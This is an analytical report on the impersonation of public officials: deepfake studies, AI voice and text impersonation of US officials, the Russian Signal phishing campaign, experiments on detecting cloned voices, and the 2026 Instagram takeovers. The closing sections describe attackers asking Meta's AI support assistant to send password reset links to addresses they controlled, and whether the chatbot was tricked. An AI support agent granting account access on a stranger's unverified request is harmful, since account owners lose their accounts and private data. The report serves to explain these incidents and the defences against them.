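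Several experiments found that a fake can influence people who know or suspect it is fake. When Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of the bribe confession without a warning, 86.5% judged the official guilty based on the video. When people were warned that the video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did, compared with 10.4% of those who saw a version with the confession covered by noise. The official and his crime were fictional, so some participants may have treated the video as part of a story they were supposed to accept. *Beyond Credibility* (2025), an experiment with 802 people, found that a deepfake harmed a politician's image even though participants found it hard to believe. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reported a similar result and found that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

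These findings apply more to smears than to false orders. Viewers may still think less of a politician after learning that a confession is fake, but soldiers have no reason to obey a surrender order they know is fake. Participants in the bribery experiments also had no other evidence about the official, whereas Ukrainians could watch Zelensky himself contradict the video. A false order is most dangerous in the minutes before a convincing denial, and none of these studies measured what people do in that time.

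### Deepfakes and hijackings since 2022

Propagandists have kept making surrender videos. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels were circulating deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers who appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos gathered about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to research by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which gen-ai.news (2026) summarised in *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers*. Lawmakers are in some ways easier targets than Zelensky because fewer people know how they normally speak and their denials reach a smaller audience.

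Those videos spread through sympathetic channels, so their makers did not need to hijack anything. Hijackers have often worked without deepfakes. The Polish Press Agency's attackers used plain text in 2024. Geo News' *Indian news channels 'hacked' during president's address* (2026) reports that in July 2026 hackers broke into the broadcasts of two Indian news channels during an address by India's president, played Pakistan's national anthem and displayed a warning message. It does not mention AI-generated video. Other hijackers have used AI-generated video. In June 2023 hacked Russian stations carried a fake address by President Putin. That December, Iranian-backed hackers interrupted television streaming services in the UAE with an AI-generated news anchor, as Microsoft reported in February 2024. There seems to be no reliable count of such cases.

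Text has practical advantages for a hijacker because it takes seconds to write and gives viewers no face or voice to examine. A deepfake may add little to the authority of a stolen official account. It would add most where people expect to see the speaker, as Ukrainians had come to expect of Zelensky. People who impersonate American officials have also sent cloned voices to their targets in private messages, where no crowd of viewers can point out the flaws.

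## AI voice and text impersonation of US officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that people posing as senior US officials had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Unlike the false Zelensky video, these messages went privately to selected people, many of them current or former senior officials and their contacts. Because the messages were private, an impersonated official couldn't deny them until someone mentioned them.

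The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), an update issued on 19 December, moved the start of the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors posed as members of Congress and as White House, cabinet-level and senior state officials. Their targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances. CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* noted that the FBI had not specified how many people or groups were involved, so several groups with different aims may be responsible.

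According to the December alert, an impostor usually starts with a text message, chats briefly about a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There the impostor may discuss trade or security policy, offer a meeting with the president, or say the target is being considered for a company's board. The impostor may then ask for a passport copy, an overseas money transfer, an introduction to someone the target knows, or an authentication code that gives the impostor access to the target's contact list.

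The suggestion to use Signal would not have seemed odd in 2025. That March, senior officials had accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group discussing plans for air strikes in Yemen, so it was widely known that cabinet members used the app. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a conversation but does not verify who is at the other end.

### How one impersonation leads to the next

Someone impersonating one official can gain control of another's account. In its May alert, the FBI described impostors sending a malicious link that supposedly moved the conversation to another platform. The attacker may obtain a target's password through such a link, or take over the account if the target shares a login code. The attacker can then approach the victim's contacts.

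A stolen contact list is useful even to an attacker who never controls the account. CyberScoop quotes a footnote in which the FBI explains that impostors use the list to send another round of messages, posing as the last victim or as "another notable figure" the new target would expect to hear from. Those messages come from an unfamiliar number, which a careful recipient may notice. An attacker who has taken over an account can send messages from the victim's real account, where they may appear below years of genuine conversation.

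### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025, someone created a Signal account with the display name "marco.rubio@state.gov" and used it to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The name looks like a State Department email address, but Signal users can choose any display name, so it was not evidence that the account belonged to Rubio.

CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes a cable about the incident that the State Department sent to all its diplomatic posts. The impostor had contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and sent one a text message inviting them to talk on the app. The department thought the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals" with AI-generated text and voice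 messages to gain access to information or accounts. It did not name a culprit.

The cable was dated 3 July, about two to three weeks after the account appeared. In *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, Lee (2025) reports that an official told the Associated Press the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated". The official spoke anonymously for a department with an interest in playing down the incident, and none of the five targets has been publicly identified. However, the approach sounds crude. A foreign minister's staff normally arrange calls with the secretary of state through embassies, so a voicemail from a new Signal account would have stood out.

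The department saw no direct threat to its own systems, but it worried that an attacker who compromised one of the targets, such as a foreign minister, could read whatever American officials had shared with that person.

The same cable described an unrelated campaign that began in April 2025. The attackers posed as a made-up State Department official and invited think-tank scholars, activists, journalists and former department officials to a meeting. They then tried to get the invitees to link an outside application to their personal Gmail accounts, which would "almost certainly" have given the attackers lasting access. Press offices give their scheduling tools the same kind of standing permission. Companies working with the department attributed the campaign to a group associated with Russia's foreign intelligence service.

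### The false Susie Wiles

A few weeks before the Rubio impersonation, senators, governors and business executives received texts and calls from someone claiming to be Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The Wall Street Journal broke the story in late May 2025. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that the messages did not come from Wiles's number and that some people who took the calls heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated.

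Wiles told colleagues she believed someone had hacked her personal phone and its contact list, because the impostor approached only prominent people on that list. In *FBI probes efforts to impersonate one of Trump's most powerful advisers*, Collins and Treene quote a White House official who said many recipients were sceptical. The White House learned about the impostor when some of them contacted it to check.

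Others believed the messages, including one asking for a list of people Trump could pardon, at least for a while, according to Salon (2025). It is unclear whether anyone sent a list. The impostor also asked questions that Wiles would have known the answers to, according to the Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles*. The FBI reportedly told the White House that it did not suspect a foreign country, but it was still trying to work out what the impostor wanted.

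The FBI then briefed congressional staff on protecting their phones. A senator complained that its advice left out stronger protections already built into most phones, as Krebs on Security's *Senator Chides FBI for Weak Advice on Mobile Security* (2025) reported.

Wiles was impersonated again the following year. In August 2026, a White House official confirmed that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged messages with an unknown person posing as her, according to NOTUS's *UK Prime Minister Texted With a Susie Wiles Impersonator*. Burnham became suspicious, and the British embassy in Washington raised the matter with the White House. The White House said the incident was unrelated to a hack of Wiles's devices, but *British PM Andy Burnham exchanged messages with someone impersonating Trump's chief* (Ronald, 2026) reported that attackers had kept trying to phish people associated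 with her in recent months.

The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump's chief of staff* (2026) cited a British official who said that Burnham had quickly grown suspicious and that the few messages were "of no significance". The Spectator's *It's no surprise that Andy Burnham was duped* (2026) reported that the exchange began before Burnham took office on 20 July and continued afterwards, which makes the claim that he quickly grew suspicious harder to accept. Neither government has released the messages. News reports in August 2026 mentioned no arrest in the 2026 case or the 2025 one.

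Burnham and the impostor apparently never spoke, so no cloned voice was involved. Hoaxers had also reached British ministers by phone and video. According to The New York Times, Boris Johnson, as foreign secretary in 2018, spoke for 18 minutes to someone claiming to be the prime minister of Armenia. David Cameron had a video call in 2024 with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. A cloned voice is most useful when the target knows how the official sounds. Johnson's caller probably did not need a good imitation, because few British politicians would recognise an Armenian prime minister's voice.

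### Russian intelligence and Signal accounts

The most successful known campaign against officials' messaging accounts used ordinary phishing. In March 2026 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had gained access to thousands of accounts worldwide, mainly on Signal. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) lists current and former US officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists among the targets.

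The hackers posed as Signal's automated support service and warned of suspicious activity on the target's account. Some victims gave up a PIN and a verification code, and lost their accounts. Others unknowingly linked the hackers' device to their accounts. Those victims could still use their accounts normally, so they had less reason to suspect that someone else was reading their messages. Access to the accounts let the hackers read messages without breaking Signal's encryption.

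Dutch intelligence services had warned the same month that the hackers had successfully phished some Dutch government employees, according to *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026). FBI director Kash Patel said the hackers could then write to others "from a trusted identity", according to Euromaidan Press' *FBI links Russian intelligence to messaging app breaches targeting US officials*.

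By June the hackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock stored copies of a user's messages. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) warns that a stolen key keeps working even if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. Generating a new key protects future backups, but the hackers may already have downloaded the old backup. The notice attributes the campaign to several groups, including officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

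Neither notice reports any use of AI in this campaign. The hackers pretended to be a chatbot, but a person can do that with a few prepared messages.

### Fake FBI staff and cloned candidates

Impostors have also posed as the FBI. In July 2026 the FBI described AI-generated videos in which one of its senior leaders appeared to encourage people to report crimes on a fake copy of its complaints website. The FBI asks people who receive messages from false officials to report them on the real site, so the fake one could deceive people trying to follow that advice. In another scheme, which the FBI did not link to AI, scammers used fake Facebook profiles to pose as agents and contact people who had already lost money.

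In October, three weeks before the midterm elections, the FBI warned that scammers were using AI to imitate candidates' voices, images and writing. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the scammers wanted campaign donations and personal data. One scheme promised donors a share of a fund that would supposedly pay out if the candidate won. Another sent people to a fake voter registration page, which requires no cloned voice. The article does not describe a particular candidate whose voice scammers cloned or state how much money they took.

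In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democrats in New Hampshire received a call in an AI clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) recounts that a political consultant, Steven Kramer, was responsible for the call. A magician received $150 to make the recording with a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million. Investigators could identify him partly because a mass call leaves records at a phone company, while a few messages from a new Signal account leave much less evidence to trace.

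The table separates the cases by what officials or reporters have said about AI.

| Case | Reported use of AI | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| False Wiles, 2025 | Voice possibly AI-generated | Some recipients believed the messages |
| False Rubio, 2025 | AI-generated voice and text | Unsuccessful, according to one official |
| False Wiles and Burnham, 2026 | None | A few text messages |
| Russian hijacking of Signal accounts, 2026 | None | Thousands of accounts |
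| Fake FBI leader, 2026 | AI-generated video | No published count of victims |
| Biden robocall, 2024 | Cloned voice | Tens of thousands of calls; effect on turnout unknown |

The table shows that attackers can take over officials' accounts in large numbers without imitating anyone's voice. This does not mean that AI makes impersonation less effective, because the Russian campaign was a large operation over many months, while the Rubio case involved five known targets, and the FBI has not published a victim count for the voice messages in its alerts.

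### Can listeners recognise a cloned voice?

Researchers have tested whether listeners can tell that a voice is artificial, and whether they accept a clone as the person it imitates. Someone who gets a voicemail that sounds like Rubio has to make both judgements, usually without any warning that the voice may be fake.

| Study | Listeners | Question | "Yes" for genuine recordings | "Yes" for clones |
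|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Is this voice real? | 67% | 39% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | Is this voice human? | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | Is this voice human? | 72% | 70% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same speaker as in another recording? | 100% (median listener) | 83% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same speaker as in another recording? | 69% | 59% |

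Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each. Listeners recognised 61% of the clones as artificial, but they also called a third of the real voices fake. In the identity test, where nobody had told them that some voices were AI-generated, most listeners accepted most of the clones as the real speaker. The median listener said "same" only 11% of the time when hearing two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything.

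Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made voice clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Listeners judged the clones to be human almost as often as they did the real speakers. This result may slightly overstate how convincing the clones are, because the researchers removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which could have made the real speakers sound less human. But an impostor can also edit recordings this way and discard any clone that sounds wrong.

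*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) is the test closest to the Rubio case because it used the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a genuine recording to be the same person in 59% of responses. The figure from Barrington and colleagues is much higher, but listeners in this test matched two genuine recordings of one person only 69% of the time. The recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people's voices vary between occasions. Listeners judged two different speakers to be the same person in 26% of responses, so clones passed for the real person much more often than other speakers did.

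In almost four-fifths of the trials in that study, listeners could not pick the speaker's name from a list of four. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people judge familiar voices more accurately, so a minister who speaks to Rubio every month would probably do better, though none of these experiments tested close colleagues.

People also rely on misleading cues to tell whether a voice is AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 clips of scam calls, half spoken by humans and half by AI. The participants were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Many took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a human, although the researchers had written the same fillers into both the human and AI versions. The study used only two human and two AI speakers, and the AI voices did not imitate anyone in particular, so the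 low score may reflect those voices more than people's general ability to detect AI. Listeners in the first of Lavan and colleagues' experiments did much better with AI voices that were not clones, calling 41% of them human compared with 81% of real voices.

Training people to recognize AI-generated voices has not helped much so far. In a 2023 experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their performance only slightly. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to artificial speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

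A conversation may offer more clues than a short message. In a small follow-up with 30 people, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions, which isn't possible with a voicemail. They also tested recordings rather than live calls.

### The FBI's advice on suspicious messages

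In both of its 2025 alerts, the FBI advises people to "listen closely to the tone and word choice" to distinguish a real contact from a cloned voice, but warns in the same sentence that the two "can sound nearly identical". If the warning is right, listening to the tone will often fail to tell them apart.

The experiments suggest that sounding real is only weak evidence that a voice is genuine, although a voice that sounds strange is a good reason to be suspicious. Suppose a voicemail is equally likely to be genuine or cloned, and the recipient decides that it sounds real. The chance that it is genuine then rises from 50% to about 63% with the rates that Barrington and colleagues found, but to only 52% with those from Lavan and colleagues' first test.

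A message's wording and content are more useful clues. Some of the people who heard from the Wiles impostor noticed that the messages didn't sound like her, and asking for facts that a chief of staff would already know also gives an impostor away. But an impostor who has read someone's old messages can avoid such mistakes, and a language model can help copy the person's style.

The FBI's better advice is to find a phone number for the supposed sender independently and call it. This works however good the clone is, because a call to the real number normally reaches the real person, even though scammers can fake the number shown on an incoming call. An attacker would have to control the official's phone or number, as the SIM swappers did with the number linked to the SEC's X account, or trick the recipient into looking up the wrong one. Calling an official's office avoids relying on a personal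 phone that someone may have hacked.

A minister can't always call the US secretary of state, but embassies and private offices handle such contacts as part of their job. The recipients who checked with the White House in 2025 used official channels like these, as did the British embassy in 2026. Their questions also alerted the White House, which could then warn others.

Checking by message is a weaker safeguard. The FBI tells people who hear from a friend on a new number to confirm it through "a previously confirmed platform", but if Russian hackers control the friend's Signal account, they can confirm the number themselves. In their March 2026 notice, the FBI and CISA therefore recommend contacting the sender another way before providing any information.

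The FBI tells people never to give a 2FA code to anyone by email, text or encrypted message. A recipient who follows that rule can refuse a request for a code without deciding whether the voice is real.

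## Meta's AI support assistant and the Instagram takeovers of 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by using an automated support service built by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They did not contact the account owners, unlike the Russian hackers who phished Signal users in early 2026 by pretending to be an automated support service.

### What Meta launched

Meta first began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025, according to its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram*. The company admitted that its "support hasn't always met expectations" and opened a help hub on both apps. It also credited AI with making accounts safer, reporting that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30%. The increase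 in the success rate is relative, so it could mean a rise from 30% to 40%, but Meta did not publish the rate itself.

On 19 March 2026, Meta released its AI support assistant wherever its Meta AI chatbot was available, promising help with account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). The assistant was an AI support agent, a language-model assistant that can act on customers' accounts as well as answer their questions. It could reset passwords, change privacy settings, edit profiles and report impostors, and it typically replied in under five seconds.

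The assistant could at first take those actions only on Facebook, with Instagram to follow. But Meta was already offering it to people locked out of either app, in "select cases in the US and Canada", and planned to add more countries soon. The assistant's first requests on Instagram therefore included some from locked-out users, whose identity is hardest to check.

Locked-out users needed faster help. The security blog Cybersecguru, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), wrote that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

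### How reset links reached the wrong people

The most authoritative description of the failure is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June 2026. It calls the service "High Touch Support", an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram. The letter does not name the Meta AI support assistant, but news reports treat the two as the same service, and the file name of the version sent to Maine includes the words "AI Support Tool".

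A locked-out user could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The system should have refused if the address the user gave differed from the one on the account. Because of a bug, it did not check this properly and sent the link even when the addresses differed. Whoever received the link could choose a new password, then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

A reset link normally tests whether someone controls the inbox that the owner registered. If the system sends the link to any other address, opening it shows only that the person asking can read their own email.

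### How many people the breach affected

An early report, Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta's AI hand over Instagram accounts*, mentioned hundreds of hijacked accounts, but the scale was still uncertain and Meta at first declined to give a number. Meta later reported that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 in Maine, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The letter to Nebraska gave a figure of 37 for that state.

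Meta calls the Nebraska count an upper bound. It includes users without 2FA whose passwords someone reset through the tool and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Some owners may have reset their own passwords this way. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and gave a new address could have used the same bug to get back in, and might look much like a thief in Meta's records. SecurityWeek applied the same caveat to the total, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gave it as "at least 20,225", which treats an upper bound as a minimum.

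The figure is an upper bound only on the accounts that attackers entered through this flaw and that Meta could identify. It leaves out owners with 2FA whose passwords an attacker changed without managing to log in, and people whose private messages were in someone else's stolen account.

Neither the Maine listing nor the Nebraska letter makes clear whether the total covers only the United States. Maine's form has a field for the total number of people affected, which suggests a worldwide figure. The two state counts also suggest this. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population but only 67 of the 20,225 people, or 0.33%. At the same rate, the whole country would have had about 6,700 victims. The two states could have unusually few victims, since people with valuable usernames may be more likely to live in California or New York, but they would have to be very unusual for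 all 20,225 people to be American. The total therefore probably includes other countries, even though Meta had introduced login help in the US and Canada first.

The New York Times report *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gave a higher figure than Meta's 20,225. The 34,000 may include accounts whose passwords attackers reset but which they couldn't enter because of 2FA. In that case, both figures could be right, and 2FA would have protected roughly 14,000 accounts. The higher figure could also cover a longer period or include victims Meta found after 5 June. Without an explanation of the gap, 20,225 is the better documented number, because Meta reported it to a state authority.

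### What the attackers could see and what Meta repaired

An attacker who logged in could see the owner's email address or phone number and date of birth, along with private messages, activity history and details of linked accounts. Meta wrote that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed", which does not rule out that information was taken. *This week in security* asked Meta to clarify and had received no answer by early the next day.

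According to the newsletter, hackers could also take over any linked accounts. In its letter, Meta listed linked accounts only as information attackers could have seen, and did not report that anyone had used them to get into other services.

Unlike Twitter in 2020, Meta has not published the number of inboxes the attackers opened. For a public body whose account was hijacked, this may be the most important missing number.

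Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the problem, and cancelled the reset links issued through the faulty path. It required a security check on every potentially affected account and told the owners to choose new passwords. It also promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and to look for similar faults in account recovery on its other platforms. According to the Maine listing, Meta notified users on 19 June, although some had received warning emails in early June. Meta did not offer users identity theft protection.

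A tool that sends links only to the registered email address cannot help owners who have lost access to it. They need another way to prove who they are, such as the optional selfie video that Meta had added to its recovery process by December 2025.

### The Obama White House and Space Force accounts

The takeovers became international news after hackers posted pro-Iranian material on two official Instagram accounts on Sunday 31 May, while the United States was at war with Iran. One was the old account of Barack Obama's White House, and the other belonged to John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force.

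The Obama White House account still had 2.4 million followers, TRT World reported. Nobody had posted there legitimately since 20 January 2017, the day Obama left office, according to IBTimes UK's *Obama White House Instagram Hack*. The hackers posted an AI-generated image of Imam Ali, a central figure in Shia Islam, holding a sword. They also posted a photograph of Qasem Soleimani, the Iranian commander killed in a US drone strike in 2020. One caption translates as "The White House is under Shiites' control". The defacement did not depend on viewers believing that the AI-generated image was real.

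Bentivegna's account had just over 1,000 followers and normally carried news for enlisted personnel, according to the Washington Examiner's *Space Force Instagram account hijacked with Iranian propaganda* (2026). The hackers used it to threaten American troops. One video combined a warning to stay away from the Middle East with a recording of "Hanoi Hannah", a North Vietnamese broadcaster who tried to demoralise American soldiers during the Vietnam War. In the recording, she told soldiers to "leave a sinking ship", according to CNN's *Hackers breach senior U.S. Space Force official's Instagram account* (2026).

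Exactly how long the posts stayed up is unclear. Air Force Times (2026) reported that Bentivegna warned people on Facebook at about 8:30 p.m. Eastern time that he had lost control of the account. The posts were gone by 1 a.m. Task & Purpose, which broke the story, wrote that the hackers had access for several hours, but the Space Force declined to give a duration. IBTimes UK reported that the posts on the Obama White House account lasted "a few hours". By comparison, the hijackers of US Central Command's Twitter account in 2015 had control for roughly 30 to 40 minutes.

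Bentivegna did not immediately get his account back when the posts were removed. On Monday the Space Force was still "working with the appropriate teams to regain access". The Washington Examiner printed that statement in the same article as Meta's statement to the paper that both accounts "were quickly secured". Both can be true if Meta had locked the hackers out but had not yet restored Bentivegna's access.

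No news report describes anyone mistaking the posts for official statements. Much of the text was in Arabic, and readers were unlikely to think the Space Force was threatening its own troops. Screenshots spread on a Reddit forum and a Facebook page for Air Force personnel, so many more people probably saw the posts than followed the account. Most of them would have learned at the same time that hackers were responsible.

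Bentivegna's warning mainly asked people not to respond to direct messages, requests or links from the account. The hackers could have used his name to approach service members privately, though no report indicates that they did. He could give this warning because he still controlled his account on Facebook, which Meta also owns. The hackers apparently had not entered that account.

### Did the same flaw lead to the defacements?

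The evidence that the hackers used Meta's support tool on these two accounts is weaker than many headlines suggested. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but disputed that they did it through the support tool, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Space Force has not explained how hackers took over its account.

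The evidence for a link to the support tool comes mainly from the hackers. Krebs on Security reported that a Telegram account showing the method on video also linked to screenshots of the defacements. Together with the timing, this makes the tool a likely explanation for the takeover of Bentivegna's account. If that explanation is right, a senior military official's account had no 2FA during a war.

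The Obama White House account is harder to judge. Only Meta has the login records, but it also had a reason to distance its new product from the most embarrassing case. An account unused for nine years could have other weaknesses, such as an old password or a forgotten mailbox, but Meta does not appear to have offered a different explanation.

It is also unclear who the hackers were. The Washington Examiner described an apparently "systematic operation by regime-aligned hackers", but neither Meta nor the Space Force named a culprit. Iranian hackers had broken into FBI director Kash Patel's personal email in March, so a state operation would have been consistent with earlier behaviour. But one of the Space Force posts combined a scene from *Game of Thrones* with a call to "ban the accounts of the haters", which sounds more like a quarrel among hackers than a message from the Iranian government.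 Sympathisers with Iran or criminals seeking attention could have posted the same material.

### The trade in short usernames

Other hackers wanted short usernames, known as "OG" handles, that they could sell. Such handles were also the first targets in the 2020 Twitter takeover. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reported that hackers were advertising apparently stolen handles, including common first names and the names of countries. According to Krebs on Security, the Telegram account that publicised the method boasted of taking names worth more than half a million dollars in total. That was the hackers' own valuation, and stolen names may sell for less.

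Before the support tool existed, thieves usually had to phish the account's owner, take over the owner's phone number or bribe someone at a phone company. The flaw in Meta's tool made it much easier to take over accounts.

The abuse lasted for more than six weeks and came to light on the day of the defacements, possibly in part because the attackers had different motives. People who sell usernames benefit from keeping a method secret, because it stops working once the platform notices, but people who deface a White House account want attention. Meta has not disclosed how it discovered the flaw, so its own monitoring may have found it that day by coincidence.

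When Meta launched the assistant in March, it said that another of its AI systems had prevented an account takeover in early tests. The system had noticed a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, which looked harmless separately. The attackers changed the passwords of many of the stolen Instagram accounts, so those accounts must have shown at least one of these signs. It is unclear whether the system was monitoring those accounts.

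Complaints from owners could also have served as an early warning, but people who had lost accounts said they had no way to reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Hackers continue to exploit Meta's AI agents*, added that Meta reportedly had no staff available to review the problem when it emerged. The company had laid off about 8,000 people in May, and Android Authority mentioned unconfirmed reports that layoffs and reassignments had cut Instagram's trust and safety division by 60%. The staff cuts may have delayed discovery of the problem, but nothing published so far shows that they did.

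### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication (2FA) stopped the attackers. Quartz (2026) wrote that attackers could bypass 2FA by changing the email address on an account. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, likewise thought the new address let attackers complete 2FA. A user quoted by Fast Company Middle East claimed to have lost several "verified, locked down accounts". IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* noted the conflict without resolving it.

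The stronger evidence suggests that 2FA kept attackers out. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that attackers could log in only where the owner had not enabled it. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who publicised the method also admitted it failed against accounts with 2FA. They were boasting about how well the method worked, so they had no obvious reason to invent this limit.

The confusion may have come from a one-time code that the tool reportedly sent during the password reset. The code resembled a 2FA code, but it authorised a new password, not a login. A verification badge does not show whether the owner has turned on 2FA, so the user's description of the accounts as "verified" does not settle whether they had it.

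Meta's count of 20,225 accounts included only those without 2FA, so it cannot show whether attackers also got past 2FA on others. The user's claim therefore deserved a direct answer from Meta, but one anonymous report is weak evidence against what both the company and the hackers said.

2FA also did not stop the password reset itself, so an owner who used it could still find that the old password no longer worked, even though the attacker could not log in. This may have happened to some people who reported being hacked. Jane Wong, a security researcher who once worked at Meta, reported an unexplained password change, repeated reset attempts and being logged out of the app several times. These details do not show whether anyone else logged in.

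Even a code sent by text message would probably have blocked this attack, according to Krebs on Security. Unlike the SIM swappers who hijacked the SEC's account in 2024, the Instagram attackers did not need to control the victim's phone number, so they would not normally have received the code.

### When the abuse began and when it ended

Meta reported to Maine that the breach occurred on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, 44 days later. Isaac and Tan reported that hackers had found the bug in March. According to Tangermann, 404 Media reviewed Telegram messages suggesting that the bug had existed for several months.

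These dates do not necessarily conflict. Hackers could have discovered the flaw in March, when Meta announced login help for Instagram users, and begun using it widely in April. Meta's date may also be the date of the earliest suspicious reset it identified, which would exclude any earlier abuse that Meta did not detect. The Telegram messages are the weakest evidence, because people who trade in stolen accounts may exaggerate how long they have known about a method. The abuse had begun by 17 April and may have started a few weeks earlier.

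Sources also disagree about when the takeovers ended. On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone announced that the company had fixed the problem. TechCrunch found that on Tuesday more users reported hacked accounts and members of a Telegram channel claimed they could still exploit the chatbot. Hutchinson relayed similar reports on Wednesday.

The word "fixed" was misleading, because in the letter it sent four days later, Meta still described repairing the address check as something it would do before relaunching the tool. Meta had switched the tool off on 31 May, which should have stopped new takeovers by this method. But according to TechCrunch, it did not secure the accounts that attackers had already entered until Monday. The delay may explain why the hackers were still able to use Bentivegna's account on Sunday evening.

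Most of Tuesday's reports have innocent explanations. Some owners may have noticed only then that they had lost an account days or weeks earlier. Others received password notices from Meta, as Stone had warned they might, and could have mistaken them for signs of an attack. Hackers could keep selling names they had already stolen, and sellers had a reason to claim that their supply would continue. TechCrunch also cautioned that hackers might not have used the same technique on every account.

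The abuse probably stopped when Meta disabled the tool. No published report since then documents a new takeover that clearly used the same flaw. However, outsiders cannot confirm that the abuse stopped without Meta's records, and the company may have missed another way to reach the faulty code.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Meta wrote in its letter that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". News reports, however, had described hackers tricking the chatbot. Inside Retail, drawing on experts who spoke to Reuters, wrote that attackers had persuaded it to reset account credentials without checking identity. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots can fall for persuasion and trickery just as human support staff can.

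In the published examples of the Instagram attack, the hackers claimed to own an account and asked the chatbot to use an email address they controlled, TechCrunch reported. This was simpler than the usual way to trick a chatbot, which is to word a request so that the chatbot does something its instructions forbid. If this chatbot's only job was to collect an address and pass it on, the request didn't violate its instructions, and the ordinary software that received the address should have rejected it. A web form connected to the same faulty code would presumably have sent the link too.

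Meta's explanation also fits several other facts. The attack took little skill and worked on thousands of accounts, as one would expect if a check was missing for everyone. 2FA still worked because it was a separate check at login. Meta plans to repair the recovery system and does not mention retraining the chatbot to screen requests more strictly.

According to several reports, the chatbot added a new email address to the victim's account, but Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an unregistered address. Reporters may have described the same event loosely. If the chatbot could change the address on file, though, Meta had given it a more dangerous power than the letter suggests.

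The "tricked" version better explains why the missing check mattered so much. Meta let an automated service act on a stranger's request, at any hour and within seconds, with no employee involved in the conversation. A person handling requests might have noticed that the address looked odd, or that similar requests kept arriving. But callers fooled Twitter's staff in 2020, and thieves have talked human support agents into handing over gaming accounts, so The Next Web was too confident in asserting that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. Still, human agents could hardly have handled so many requests so quickly, and each request would have given somebody a chance to become suspicious.

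Meta's wording also depends on a narrow definition of "the tool". Elsewhere in the same letter, the company described a vulnerability in "an AI-assisted account recovery system", which includes both the chatbot and the code behind it. Meta built and connected both parts, and the account owners had no reason to care which one failed.

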